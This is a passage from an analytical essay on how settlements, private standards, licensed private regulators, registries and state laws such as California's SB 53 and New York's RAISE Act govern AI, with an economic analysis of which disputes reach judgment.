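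Weinstein thought some important cases should not settle. As a young lawyer he had worked on the briefs in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools. Some officials had offered to improve Black schools if they stayed segregated, and he thought the plaintiffs were right to refuse. But he favored settling when Vietnam veterans sued the manufacturers of the herbicide Agent Orange. The veterans would probably have lost at trial because the scientific evidence was weak and the manufacturers had strong legal defenses. The settlement gave the veterans ten years of insurance against diseases that the herbicide might have caused, and social services in every state.

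Weinstein thought that most mass disputes should settle after some trials. He tried about seventy asbestos cases, and the verdicts helped lawyers put a value on thousands of others. In suits over DES, a drug that injured the daughters of women who took it, many plaintiffs could not tell which company had made the pills. Appellate courts in New York and California changed the law so that each manufacturer paid according to its share of production, and settlements followed. Early decisions can also protect defendants. Courts eventually rejected broad claims about the harm from breast implants for lack of scientific evidence. Weinstein thought that more trials on the merits might have saved some manufacturers from needless bankruptcy.

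Fiss denied that anyone could sort cases in advance into those that should settle and those that should not. Weinstein's examples do not refute him, because Weinstein was sorting cases afterwards. Weinstein's experience does suggest that a few decisions can guide many settlements. But courts can make those decisions only if someone first refuses to settle, and Weinstein admitted that mass settlement without trials holds back some useful development of the law.

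### Rules before anyone is hurt

Lawsuits usually begin after an injury, while many rules for AI are meant to prevent one. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argued in Hyperdimensional's *On Private Governance* that the United States should for now rely on private governance at least as much as on laws and regulations. He uses the term for all rule-setting outside formal government, including by standards bodies and insurers. He does not mean that AI companies should be left to govern themselves.

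Ball wrote that nobody yet knew how to formally evaluate an AI system's safety or reliability, or even how to state the goals of regulation precisely. The first rules will therefore probably be wrong, and whoever makes them must be able to change them quickly. Ball does not want governments to have that ability. A state can imprison people and take their property, so its rules should be stable enough for people to know in advance what is forbidden. A private body has no such powers, so it can experiment safely. Once experience has shown which rules work, a legislature can adopt them.

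Ball regards the slowness of governments as a protection, whereas most people who mention it are complaining. He admits that private governance is a risk because it requires trust in the AI field, and he wants transparency rules and government oversight of the private institutions. He does not reject statutes either. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that statutes on frontier AI should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses.

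Ball compared much of current AI policy to a spacecraft crew debating environmental permits on the way to Mars when they have more urgent work to do. A reader replied beneath the essay that permits would become urgent if someone planned to pour toxic chemicals into the colony's water. This is the weakest point in Ball's argument. Experimenting with rules makes sense when society can survive the mistakes and learn from them, but some proposed AI laws are meant to prevent disasters that would leave no second chance. His reasoning also depends on market pressure. In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht shares Ball's general vision but sees limits to it for very powerful systems and where national security takes over development.

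Marchant has made the best-known argument from speed. In *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he doubts proposals like Elon Musk's demand that the government regulate AI as it does food, drugs, aircraft and cars. His reason is the "pacing problem", which arises when a technology affects society too quickly for laws to protect people in time. He gives the example of nanotechnology in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). Some participants in discussions fifteen years earlier had insisted that only binding law was acceptable, but in 2021 the United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology.

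Soft law can be enforced without a regulator. For example, leading journals will not publish stem cell research unless the scientists show that they followed agreed standards, and being unable to publish damages a scientist's career. Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez looked for such mechanisms in 634 soft-law programs for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure that their commitments were met. Despite its flaws, Marchant still prefers soft law to waiting for legislation.

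Other supporters present private rules as the best available choice in poor conditions. Mueller and Yoo (2026), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, call voluntary standards the most promising "second-best" approach, provided that companies and other interested groups develop them in an open process. The Regulatory Review's *The Case for Private AI Governance* (2025) adds the democratic argument that AI products cross state borders easily, which tempts state legislators to regulate conduct in other states, where people cannot vote them out. That is a fair objection to some state laws, but it also applies to standards bodies, whose members those people do not elect either.

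### How a voluntary rule can become law

Private bargains have become law before. Menkel-Meadow points out that joint custody began as a compromise in divorce settlements and states later wrote it into their statutes. Supporters of soft law expect something similar for AI, and think that courts and insurers can give force to a standard even before a legislature acts.

In the invented chatbot case, the woman must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. If no statute or precedent defines reasonable care for chatbots, her lawyer can turn to a published standard. An obvious choice is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. The lawyer could argue that a careful developer would have followed it. If the court agrees, the framework will have helped determine who pays, and other developers will have a new reason to follow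 it.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Incentives or Obligations?*, courts already use such frameworks to define the standard of care. The law firm Hogan Lovells warns that plaintiffs may also cite a company's own AI policies and public statements, including promises made for publicity, as evidence of a duty the company failed to meet. The firm advises companies to write realistic policies and follow them, which may make their promises more honest but less ambitious. In the same analysis, also published by Corporate Compliance Insights, the firm expects courts to piece together the meaning of reasonable care from many sources because no single federal standard exists.

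This route works only if some cases get far enough for a judge to decide whether the NIST framework describes reasonable care. The next developer would learn little more from a jury verdict without a written opinion than from a settlement.

Proposals to shield companies from lawsuits would narrow the route further. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes letting developers volunteer for certification by private bodies under government oversight, in exchange for protection from liability when customers misuse their models. A commentary in The Dispatch notes that companies would have little reason to join such a system unless liability remained a serious threat. A reform that makes lawsuits less of a threat would therefore weaken private governance.

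Insurers can act earlier by requiring companies that want cover for AI lawsuits to show that they follow a recognized standard. Marchant thinks an insurer's refusal to provide cover can be a powerful incentive. But to set a price, insurers need some idea of how often claims will arise and how much they will cost. Confidential settlements hide part of that information, at least from insurers that did not pay them. Corporate Compliance Insights reported in April 2026 that insurance coverage was still catching up with AI risks.

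Legislatures can adopt a voluntary standard directly. The Future of Privacy Forum found that Colorado, Texas, California, New York and Montana had done so in different ways. Some laws require companies to use a standard, while others offer a "safe harbor", which protects a company from liability if it has followed one. The same standard can therefore be mandatory in one state and a legal defense in another. A safe harbor also makes it more important to draft the standard well, because a weak one would protect companies from liability to the people they injure.

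Brookings offers Wi-Fi as a model. Engineers developed the Wi-Fi 6 standard, and in 2020 the Federal Communications Commission, impressed by its potential, opened new radio spectrum for Wi-Fi devices. But manufacturers already wanted their devices to work together, so a company that ignored the standard would mostly have hurt itself. Marchant recognizes that AI is harder. A company that follows a guideline against manipulating users, for instance, gives up profit, and a rival that ignores it may gain.

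### Claims that evidence can test

**Speed.** Brookings notes that a federal agency often takes more than a year to finalize a proposed rule. Officials finalized the framework for Executive Order 14409 in about two months, but the White House did not publish it, whereas agencies spend part of that year publishing a draft and answering objections. Brookings, whose AI program receives money from Microsoft, concedes that voluntary technical standards can also take years. Legislatures can sometimes act in time, as California and New York did on frontier models. A fair comparison would measure the time from the discovery of a problem to the day companies change their conduct, since a quickly signed agreement may not change what companies do.

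Developers know things about their models that legislators cannot find in public documents, and they may share more in a negotiation than in a lawsuit. The Federation of American Scientists adds that companies that help write a rule are less likely to fight it. But they may write it to suit themselves, by choosing tests that their models already pass or requirements that a small competitor cannot afford. One way to check is to see whether an agreement made any company do something costly that it was not already doing.

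The Dispatch raises the longer-term worry that officials who leave the details to private bodies will lose touch with the technology and become less able to regulate it. A testing agreement could have the opposite effect if government staff examine the models themselves, get enough access, and can use what they learn.

Two parties can amend an agreement quickly, while a statute may remain in force long after the technology it describes has disappeared. The same flexibility lets a company drop a promise when keeping it becomes expensive, which is often when the public most needs it. The Federation of American Scientists notes that a developer that departs from the framework under Executive Order 14409 risks only public criticism and damage to its reputation. A commitment's revision history can show whether it became stricter or looser, and whether the company gave its reasons before or after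 it needed the change.

Ball's strongest reason for patience is that a bad statute could lock in the wrong rule for years. If the danger is real, however, people who never agreed to take part may be hurt while private bodies experiment. A voluntary standard also becomes much harder to change once courts, insurers and legislatures rely on it, and the companies with the most to gain may have written its first version. A statute can at least include an expiry date, or impose a general duty of care and leave the technical details to later rules. The case for private experiments is therefore stronger when someone outside the industry reviews the results before they become law.

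## The case for agreements made under public law

Ball's case for private experiments is stronger when someone outside the industry checks the results. Supporters of a third position would let companies, plaintiffs and agencies write detailed rules among themselves, as long as public law determines who may make such an agreement, what they must publish and who may object. American labor law works similarly. An employer and a union write their own contract, but a federal statute governs which union may sign it and gives workers a vote on who represents them.

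People who hold this view accept that legislators and judges cannot specify how to test a language model, but they argue that the engineers who can do so should not also decide how much danger the public must tolerate.

### Licensed private regulators

The most developed proposals come from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist at Johns Hopkins University. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), she argues that debates about AI focus on what the rules should be and neglect the institutions that would produce and enforce them. She and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed an institution called a regulatory market.

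Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, start from two failures in current policy, which they call a technical deficit and a democratic deficit. The technical deficit is that governments cannot turn a goal such as fairness into tests that engineers can run. Governments therefore leave the job to industry standards bodies, and the democratic deficit is that private actors then make choices for which they do not answer to citizens.

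One of Hadfield and Clark's examples is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for managing AI systems. A business that follows it must set objectives, assess its impact on people and keep records, but the business chooses the objectives and how to measure them. Outsiders also have trouble getting access to such standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the fourteen AI standards that ISO had produced by summer 2022, under a license that forbade them to share the text. In 2024 the European Court of Justice ruled that the public must have free access to European standards that EU law treats as a way to show compliance.

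Hadfield and Clark accept some private standards. In 1836 the Franklin Institute, a private body, developed safety standards for steam boilers, and voters had little need to supervise it because everyone agreed that riverboat boilers should not explode. People disagree much more about when a hiring system is biased. Hadfield and Clark think that making standards committees more open would not solve this problem, because private experts would still be deciding a political question.

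In a regulatory market, the government would first choose an outcome. For the invented chatbot that gave bad advice about a cold remedy, the government might decide that no more than one in 100,000 answers about drug combinations may be dangerously wrong. It would then license several private organizations as regulators if they could show that their methods achieve this. A statute would require every chatbot developer to hire one of them. The licensed regulator would write the detailed requirements, such as a check against a drug database and automatic sampling of live conversations, and penalize a developer that broke them. A developer that satisfied its regulator would also satisfy the government. The government would audit the regulators and could suspend the license of any whose methods did not work.

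Hadfield agrees with Ball that nobody yet knows how to evaluate AI systems well, and adds that finding out will take more money and talent than a public agency can attract. Competition is supposed to produce the missing methods, because regulators that compete for customers would have a reason to invest in cheaper and better tests.

Private regulators would also have a reason to be lenient, since developers choose which regulator to hire. Hadfield replies that a regulator would lose its whole business if the government found that it had missed its targets or taken bribes. If there were several regulators, the government could more easily shut one down, and each would have an incentive to report a rival that misled officials. She does not claim that private regulators would be immune to capture, meaning that they come to serve the companies they oversee, but she thinks the risk is probably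 no higher than for public agencies, which have limited budgets and whose staff often move to and from industry.

This reply is persuasive when harm is common enough to count. Officials could sample a million answers about medicines and discover which regulator's customers made the most mistakes. They could not do the same for the risk that a model will help someone build a biological weapon, which is one of Hadfield's examples. A careless regulator might look as good as a careful one for years, until a disaster happened. Hadfield acknowledges that the whole scheme depends on the government's ability to supervise the regulators.

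Competition may also be weak where the danger is greatest. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so even if there are fewer regulators than regulated companies, as Hadfield expects, one company could provide much of a regulator's income and threaten to leave. The closest existing institution, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), has no competitors. It is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers, and a federal agency must approve the rules. FINRA shows that private rule-making under public supervision can last, but it provides little evidence about whether competing regulators would stay strict.

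California has enacted something like the licensing part of the plan. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 creates a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 sets standards for auditors' independence. The state must open a registry of auditors by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may perform the audits the law covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). These auditors would assess whether a company has the internal controls it needs to comply with state law, whereas Hadfield's regulators would write many of the rules themselves.

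OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was setting up its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. Illinois passed a law in July that requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year.

### Registering models and agents

A regulator cannot act on a model it does not know about. In July 2023, Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry for the most advanced models, starting just above the size of GPT-4, then the largest model available. They chose this threshold because governments knew little about larger models, not to suggest that danger begins at that size.

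A developer would have to register a model before deploying it in the country. It would have to disclose the model's size, the computing power and data used to train it, the tests it had run, and what it knew about the model's abilities and risks. It would not have to pass any test. The government would keep the information confidential, as it does with tax returns, and could punish incomplete or fraudulent disclosure.

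Hadfield would also penalize businesses that bought access to an unregistered model, just as employers can face penalties for failing to check that a new worker may legally work in the country. Developers, including those based abroad, would then have to register if they wanted customers. The rule would give the government what Hadfield calls an "off-switch". If one developer reported a dangerous ability that others had not tested for, officials could suspend the registration of the affected models, and businesses would have to stop using them. This might require software that checks a model's registration every time a customer sends it a request.

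Hadfield proposes a separate registry for AI agents, systems that carry out plans on their own, for example by signing contracts or hiring people. Its main purpose is to help courts. Someone who wants to sue a corporation can look up its legal address and the person who accepts court papers for it, but a supplier cheated by an AI agent may not know whose agent it was. The public registry would connect each agent to a person or company that a court could hold responsible. If legislators eventually decided that agents should own property and answer lawsuits in their own names, as corporations do, the registry would identify the agents and their assets.

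The two registries would affect public reasoning differently. The public could consult the registry for agents, which would help people bring claims that end in published rulings. The registry for models would make developers answer to officials, but outsiders would learn little from it. Hadfield accepts this, and says other laws can require public disclosure. But a power to shut down a widely used product overnight would need some published grounds and a way to challenge its use in court. Otherwise officials and a developer could bargain over a suspension in private, much as the invented state agency kept a chatbot's error rates confidential.

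### How outsiders can already object

American law gives people a say in some private agreements they did not negotiate. For example, under Rule 23(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can approve a class-action settlement only after class members have had a chance to object and the judge has found the settlement "fair, reasonable, and adequate."

The rule had a large effect on Google Books. Google had scanned millions of library books without asking the copyright owners, and authors and publishers sued in 2005. Their proposed settlement would have allowed Google to sell access to many out-of-print books unless the owners opted out. Grimmelmann (2013), in *Future Conduct and the Limits of Class-Action Settlements*, calculates that if an author died in 2050, the settlement would have covered their books until 2120. Judge Denny Chin received hundreds of submissions, most of them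 critical, and the Justice Department also objected. He rejected the settlement in 2011, so the authors' case continued. In 2013 he ruled that the scanning was fair use, meaning that it did not need permission. An appeals court agreed in 2015, setting a precedent that AI companies have since relied on in their own copyright cases.

Grimmelmann is mainly concerned about settlements that excuse a defendant for things it has not yet done. In his invented example, a soup company gives its customers food poisoning, pays those who fell ill, and in return is released from all liability for its past and future conduct. The payments may be fair for a day of stomach trouble, but the next batch might cause botulism, and the company now has less reason to be careful. Grimmelmann would let a class settlement release future claims only if the class could have lost them in litigation. The rule would stop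 a chatbot developer from settling one lawsuit to gain immunity for harmful answers from later versions. The book authors' settlement with Anthropic over pirated books, for instance, released only claims about past conduct.

Even a release of claims about past conduct can harm people who do not yet know they are injured. Weinstein defended the Agent Orange settlement for giving veterans ten years of insurance, but Grimmelmann points out that it provided nothing for those who died or became disabled after 1994. Some veterans who later developed cancer found that the money was gone and the settlement barred their claims. A federal appeals court eventually allowed two of them to sue, because nobody had adequately represented the interests of future victims. In two asbestos cases in the 1990s, the Supreme Court had similarly refused to let one group of representatives bargain for both present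 and future victims.

Those cases are exceptions. *Empirical Study of Class Actions in Four Federal District Courts* (Willging, Hooper and Niemic, 1996) found that judges approved about nine in ten proposed settlements without changes. Some of these settlements may have been good because the lawyers knew a judge would read them. But the figure also fits Fiss's warning that a judge hears little criticism once both sides want approval. Rule 23(e) works best when objectors have their own lawyers and money, as many did in the Google case.

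Congress created a similar safeguard for federal antitrust cases in 1974, when it passed the Tunney Act after a scandal over the Justice Department's settlement with the conglomerate ITT, which had pledged money for the Republican convention. The department must publish a proposed consent decree and explain its likely effect on competition, then accept comments for 60 days and reply to them. The defendant must disclose most of its lobbying contacts with the government about the decree. A judge then decides whether the decree is in the public interest.

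Judges have limited power to review antitrust decrees under the Tunney Act, as Microsoft's first decree showed. In 1994 the Justice Department accused the company of using its licensing terms to keep rival operating systems off personal computers, and filed a proposed decree with its complaint. Judge Stanley Sporkin refused to approve it, partly because it ignored other practices that competitors had complained about. A federal appeals court reversed him in 1995, holding that a judge may not reject a decree because the government chose not to bring additional claims, and gave the case to a different judge. Congress told judges in 2004 to review decrees more seriously, but they still defer heavily to the government. The act has a more reliable benefit in requiring the government to explain the settlement in writing and answer its critics.

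Some states also limit what parties can keep secret. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act, passed in 1990, bars courts from issuing orders that conceal a public hazard, and voids private agreements to the extent that they conceal one. Public hazards include products that have caused injury and are likely to cause more. Anyone substantially affected by the secrecy, including a journalist, can challenge it in court. In *Stivers v. Ford Motor Credit* (2000), however, a Florida appeals court held that the act did not cover alleged economic fraud.

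A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice would probably fit the definition better than one that overcharges its users. If the woman in the invented case lived in Florida, the developer might not be able to enforce her promise to conceal the fault, but nobody can challenge an agreement without knowing that it exists.

None of these laws covers the contracts that most people sign with technology companies. Woods (2024), in *The New Social Contracts*, argues that terms of service now act as public law for the internet, because they affect what hundreds of millions of people may say and how much privacy they have. Courts mostly ask whether each user agreed, and seldom consider how the contracts affect society. Woods proposes that judges use an old doctrine that lets them refuse to enforce a contract that violates public policy. Individual users have little incentive to bring such a case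 and may lack standing, the legal right to bring it. He therefore suggests that state attorneys general sue on the public's behalf.

Woods calls this an ugly, second-best solution. He dislikes letting unelected judges overrule private bargains, but he has little faith in Congress and doubts that anyone could write the right statute so early. Hadfield's institutions would shape private rules before they cause harm, while a court using Woods's doctrine could act only after a contract was in force. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of government procurement, raises a related concern about regulation by contract in military AI.

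### Turning pledges into duties

The clearest use of the third position for AI is California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. Several companies had already published policies on how they would handle catastrophic risks. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write such a policy, publish it and comply with it. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. A company still writes its own policy and can weaken it, but it must publish any significant change, with a justification, within 30 days.

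The law therefore increases accountability and public reasoning without specifying how safe a model must be, so a developer can limit its obligations by promising little. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point, because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws by trusting companies to choose their own precautions and letting the government verify what they say. They think California still needs better ways to evaluate models and must ensure it hears enough about serious incidents. Several contributors have since changed jobs. Cuéllar, who helped to propose the national registry, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the report, is at OpenAI. Their moves show how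 few people work both on these rules and at the companies they cover, though this does not discredit the analysis.

Critics think that companies had too much influence over SB 53. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the bill's safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied them. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also reduced the number of workers whom the law protects when they report dangers. This matters because the law relies on companies to describe their own risks, and an employee may be the only person who can tell the state that a description is false.

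New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, negotiated changes with legislators, and signed a revised version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million face the strictest duties and must also publish a safety framework.

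The act includes a form of registration. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). The statement must identify the company, its contacts and, if it is privately held, its owners, as Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains. With this information, officials and courts can identify a company to pursue, but they get much less information about each model than Hadfield wanted.

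New York's act requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, while California's SB 53 allows 15 days unless someone is in imminent danger. The public will not normally see New York's reports because the act exempts them from the state's public records law (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). California also keeps its incident reports confidential. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests sharing the reports with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. More officials could then question a developer, but the public would still have to rely on those officials.

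Members of the public can report an incident but cannot sue under New York's RAISE Act. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains that only the state attorney general can enforce it. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

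New York has been preparing to use these powers. Its AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*) and opened registration on November 10. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). It is too early to know whether the office can check what the companies tell it.

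The European Union's AI Act requires anyone who provides a general-purpose AI model in the EU to document the model and respect copyright law, among other things. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how to carry out these duties. Independent experts led the drafting, and about a thousand companies, researchers and civil society groups took part.

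A company that follows the code can use it as evidence that it complies with the act. A company that refuses to sign has the same duties but must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under the act's timetable, the duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The code is therefore voluntary but has legal weight, and many outsiders could comment on the drafts. The US federal framework for reviewing covered frontier models has neither feature.

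### OpenAI's agreements with two states

Public law can determine who negotiates an agreement without giving anyone else a formal way to object, as happened when OpenAI changed its corporate structure. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it wanted to turn its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue a social mission as well as profit. Because state attorneys general protect charitable assets, the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, could have sued to stop the change.

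On October 28, 2025, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, stated that she did not object to OpenAI's restructuring, and California's, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. In return, OpenAI accepted several terms on safety. Directors of the new company must consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide safety and security questions. The nonprofit keeps the power to appoint and remove those directors. The nonprofit's safety and security committee can require precautions or stop the release of a model, and the committee's chair may not be a director of the company. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

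These terms go further than most company pledges, and two state attorneys general can enforce them. The states published the main documents, so outsiders know what OpenAI promised. But the announced terms do not require the safety committee to publicly explain why it allowed a model's release. The committee could stop a dangerous product, or approve one for bad reasons, without anyone outside OpenAI and the attorneys general's offices learning why.

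Nobody else had a formal role in approving the bargain. More than 60 California nonprofits had joined a coalition that urged Bonta to protect the charity's assets, but neither they nor users and former employees had a right to make him answer their objections. If this had been a federal antitrust decree, the Tunney Act would have required a comment period, a written reply and a judge's approval. Fiss's concern about government lawyers who bargain away public claims applies well here, because each attorney general gave up a chance to have a court decide whether the restructuring was lawful. However, voters in their states could at least read the terms and vote the attorneys general out of office.

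### Anthropic's draft bill

A statute can govern private agreements fairly only if the companies it regulates do not control its terms. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, organizations that evaluate models would need no license, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and some state laws would be overridden. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

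Anthropic's draft fits awkwardly with the regulatory market that its co-founder Clark proposed with Hadfield. In that market, the government can withdraw an evaluator's license, and this threat is the main protection against evaluators who please their customers. The draft leaves out this power. Its requirement to go to court is easier to defend, since a judge would hear both sides and would probably publish reasons. But proof of imminent catastrophe is a high standard for an unreleased model, especially if the developer holds most of the evidence.

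Critics also had reason to object that a regulated company was drafting its own rules. But companies and campaign groups often send draft bills to legislators, Anthropic knows things about frontier models that congressional staff do not, and Congress was free to change or ignore the text. The secrecy is harder to defend, because the notice-and-comment duties of federal agencies do not apply to a draft that a company gives to members of Congress, and the public could read Anthropic's draft only because someone leaked it.

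## Which disputes reach a judgment

Judges rule only on disputes that someone brings to court and the parties fail to settle. If those disputes are unusual, the resulting rules may favor one side or fit ordinary cases badly. This matters to supporters of public rulings, who count on judges to set rules for people outside the case, and to Moffitt and Weinstein, who defend settlement but want judges to decide enough cases for lawyers to estimate what the others are worth.

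### When both sides would rather settle

Economists usually start by comparing what each side expects to win or lose in court. A claimant will not settle for less than she expects to gain from a trial after paying her costs. The company she is suing will not pay more than it expects to lose, including its own costs. If her minimum is below the company's maximum, both would do better to settle for any sum in between than to go to trial.

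Suppose that a claimant and an AI company both think she has a 50 percent chance of winning $10 million, and that a trial would cost each of them $1 million. She expects to win $5 million on average and keep $4 million after costs. The company expects to pay $6 million on average, including its own costs. Both would therefore do better to settle for any sum between $4 million and $6 million than to go to trial.

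Now suppose that a ruling against the company would also cost it $40 million in later suits. A defeat would then cost $50 million in all, so the company will pay up to $26 million to avoid an even chance of losing. The claimant would still accept $4 million. She may get far more if she knows how much a defeat would cost the company, but either way the case settles and nobody else learns what the law requires.

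A publisher in her place might want the rule as well as the money. If it values a favorable ruling at $50 million on top of the award, it will accept no less than $29 million, which is half of $60 million, less its costs. The company will pay at most $26 million, so the case goes to trial. To prefer a trial, a claimant has to care about the rule more than the company does. At these odds, the publisher must value the ruling at more than $44 million.

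The example assumes that both sides agree on the odds. In the standard model, which Landes, Posner and the economist John Gould developed in the early 1970s, cases go to trial because the two sides disagree about the odds. If the claimant puts her chance of winning at 70 percent and the company puts it at 40, she wants at least $6 million and the company will pay no more than $5 million. With $10 million at stake and $2 million in total costs, her estimate must exceed the company's by more than 20 percentage points to rule out a settlement. Klerman and Lee (2025) point out in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* that the two sides may fail to settle even when a settlement would suit both. Each may hold out for a bigger share, or one may have information that the other lacks.

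The example also assumes that winning would not help the company in other cases. If a win would save it $40 million in later suits, that possible saving offsets the possible loss at even odds, and the company will again pay no more than $6 million. In the same way, a publisher that would lose $50 million in licensing income after an unfavorable ruling will settle for $4 million. Two industries can therefore care a great deal about a rule and still settle without getting a ruling on it.

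### Companies that expect more lawsuits

The company's interest in later cases has a much larger effect when the odds are uneven. In the table, a defeat costs the company $40 million in later suits and a win saves it the same amount, while the claimant cares only about her own award.

| Claimant's chance of winning | Least she will accept | Most the company will pay | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
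| 80% | $7 million | $33 million | Settlement |
| 50% | $4 million | $6 million | Settlement |
| 20% | $1 million | Nothing, because it values the trial at $21 million | Trial |

The company pays to settle the strong claim and fights the weak one in court. A judge who sees only the weak claim will probably rule for the company, and later courts may follow that ruling.

In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, Galanter (1974) argued without a formal model that he expected precedent to lean toward repeat players, even if every judge was impartial. Repeat players, such as insurers, are often in court, while "one-shotters", such as accident victims and divorcing spouses, seldom are. A one-shotter has a large stake in one result and little reason to care about the next case, so she will give up the chance of a good rule for money. A repeat player can give up money in one case for the chance of a rule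 that helps it in later ones.

One of his examples came from Stewart Macaulay's study of American car manufacturers, whose dealers could sue them under a federal good-faith statute. A manufacturer might spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000, to get guidance for the future. A dealer's lawyer, often working for a share of the winnings, could not match that. The manufacturers settled the cases in which the facts favored the dealer, fought the rest, and obtained a series of favorable rulings. An AI developer that faces hundreds of similar injury claims could do the same.

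Galanter did not think this strategy decided the content of the law. Judges have their own traditions and preferences, and only a small share of lawsuits involve a disagreement about what the rule is. Large organizations also fail to act in their own long-term interest. An insurer's staff, for example, may take a large claim to trial because approving a big payment could damage their careers. And the strategy works less well if news of settlements spreads. Galanter had heard that settlements in car accident cases served as a kind of precedent among lawyers. A company that pays $26 million to avoid a ruling has a strong reason to keep the figure secret, since the next claimant would ask for as much.

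Some figures Galanter cited fit his theory less well than he suggested. In the 1960s the US government took only a tenth of its eligible defeats to the Supreme Court, while its opponents took nearly half of theirs. The government won about 70 percent of the appeals it brought, but appellants in general won about two-thirds, so being selective seems to have gained it little. It stood out in the cases its opponents appealed, winning 56 percent of them.

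Later researchers tested the theory more directly. *The Rule of Law and the Litigation Process* (Albiston, 1999) examined judicial opinions on the Family and Medical Leave Act, a 1993 law that lets many workers take unpaid leave. Much depended on summary judgment, in which a judge decides a case without a trial because the important facts are not in dispute. An employer that wins summary judgment gets a ruling in its favor, while one that is refused it can still settle before a trial or an appeal. Workers who settle get something for themselves, but their experiences don't shape the law that governs later workers. Albiston called this a paradox of "losing by winning". Nancy Gertner, a former federal judge, later made a similar argument about employment discrimination law in *Losers' Rules* (2012).

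Lempert (1999), in *A Classic at 25*, accepted that summary judgment could skew precedent in this way but doubted that repeat play was the cause. Nobody had checked whether the employers in Albiston's cases expected more suits over family leave. Their lawyers may have sought summary judgment routinely, and Republican presidents had appointed many of the judges. Lempert had similar doubts about a study of federal appeals from 1925 to 1988 by Donald Songer and colleagues. The federal government won 51 percent of the appeals it brought, state and local governments 46 percent, businesses 31 percent and individuals 26 percent. Governments may have done well because judges trust them more and because busy government lawyers drop their weaker appeals. Businesses, which are closer to Galanter's typical repeat player, did only slightly better than individuals.

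Lempert concluded that researchers had not yet shown that repeat play matters apart from wealth and power. That objection has limited force for AI, because the largest developers are rich and also expect many similar suits, so an injured user faces both advantages. The distinction matters more for remedies, because paying for a better lawyer would reduce the company's advantage from wealth but would not stop it from settling the cases it expects to lose.

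### How tried cases differ from settled ones

Precedent would come from an unrepresentative sample of disputes even if neither side cared about later cases. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) explains why with a model in which the facts of each dispute fall somewhere on a line and the legal standard is a point on it. In a negligence case, the line measures how careful the defendant was, and the standard is the least care the law allows. Both sides know the standard, but each can only estimate how careful the defendant was.

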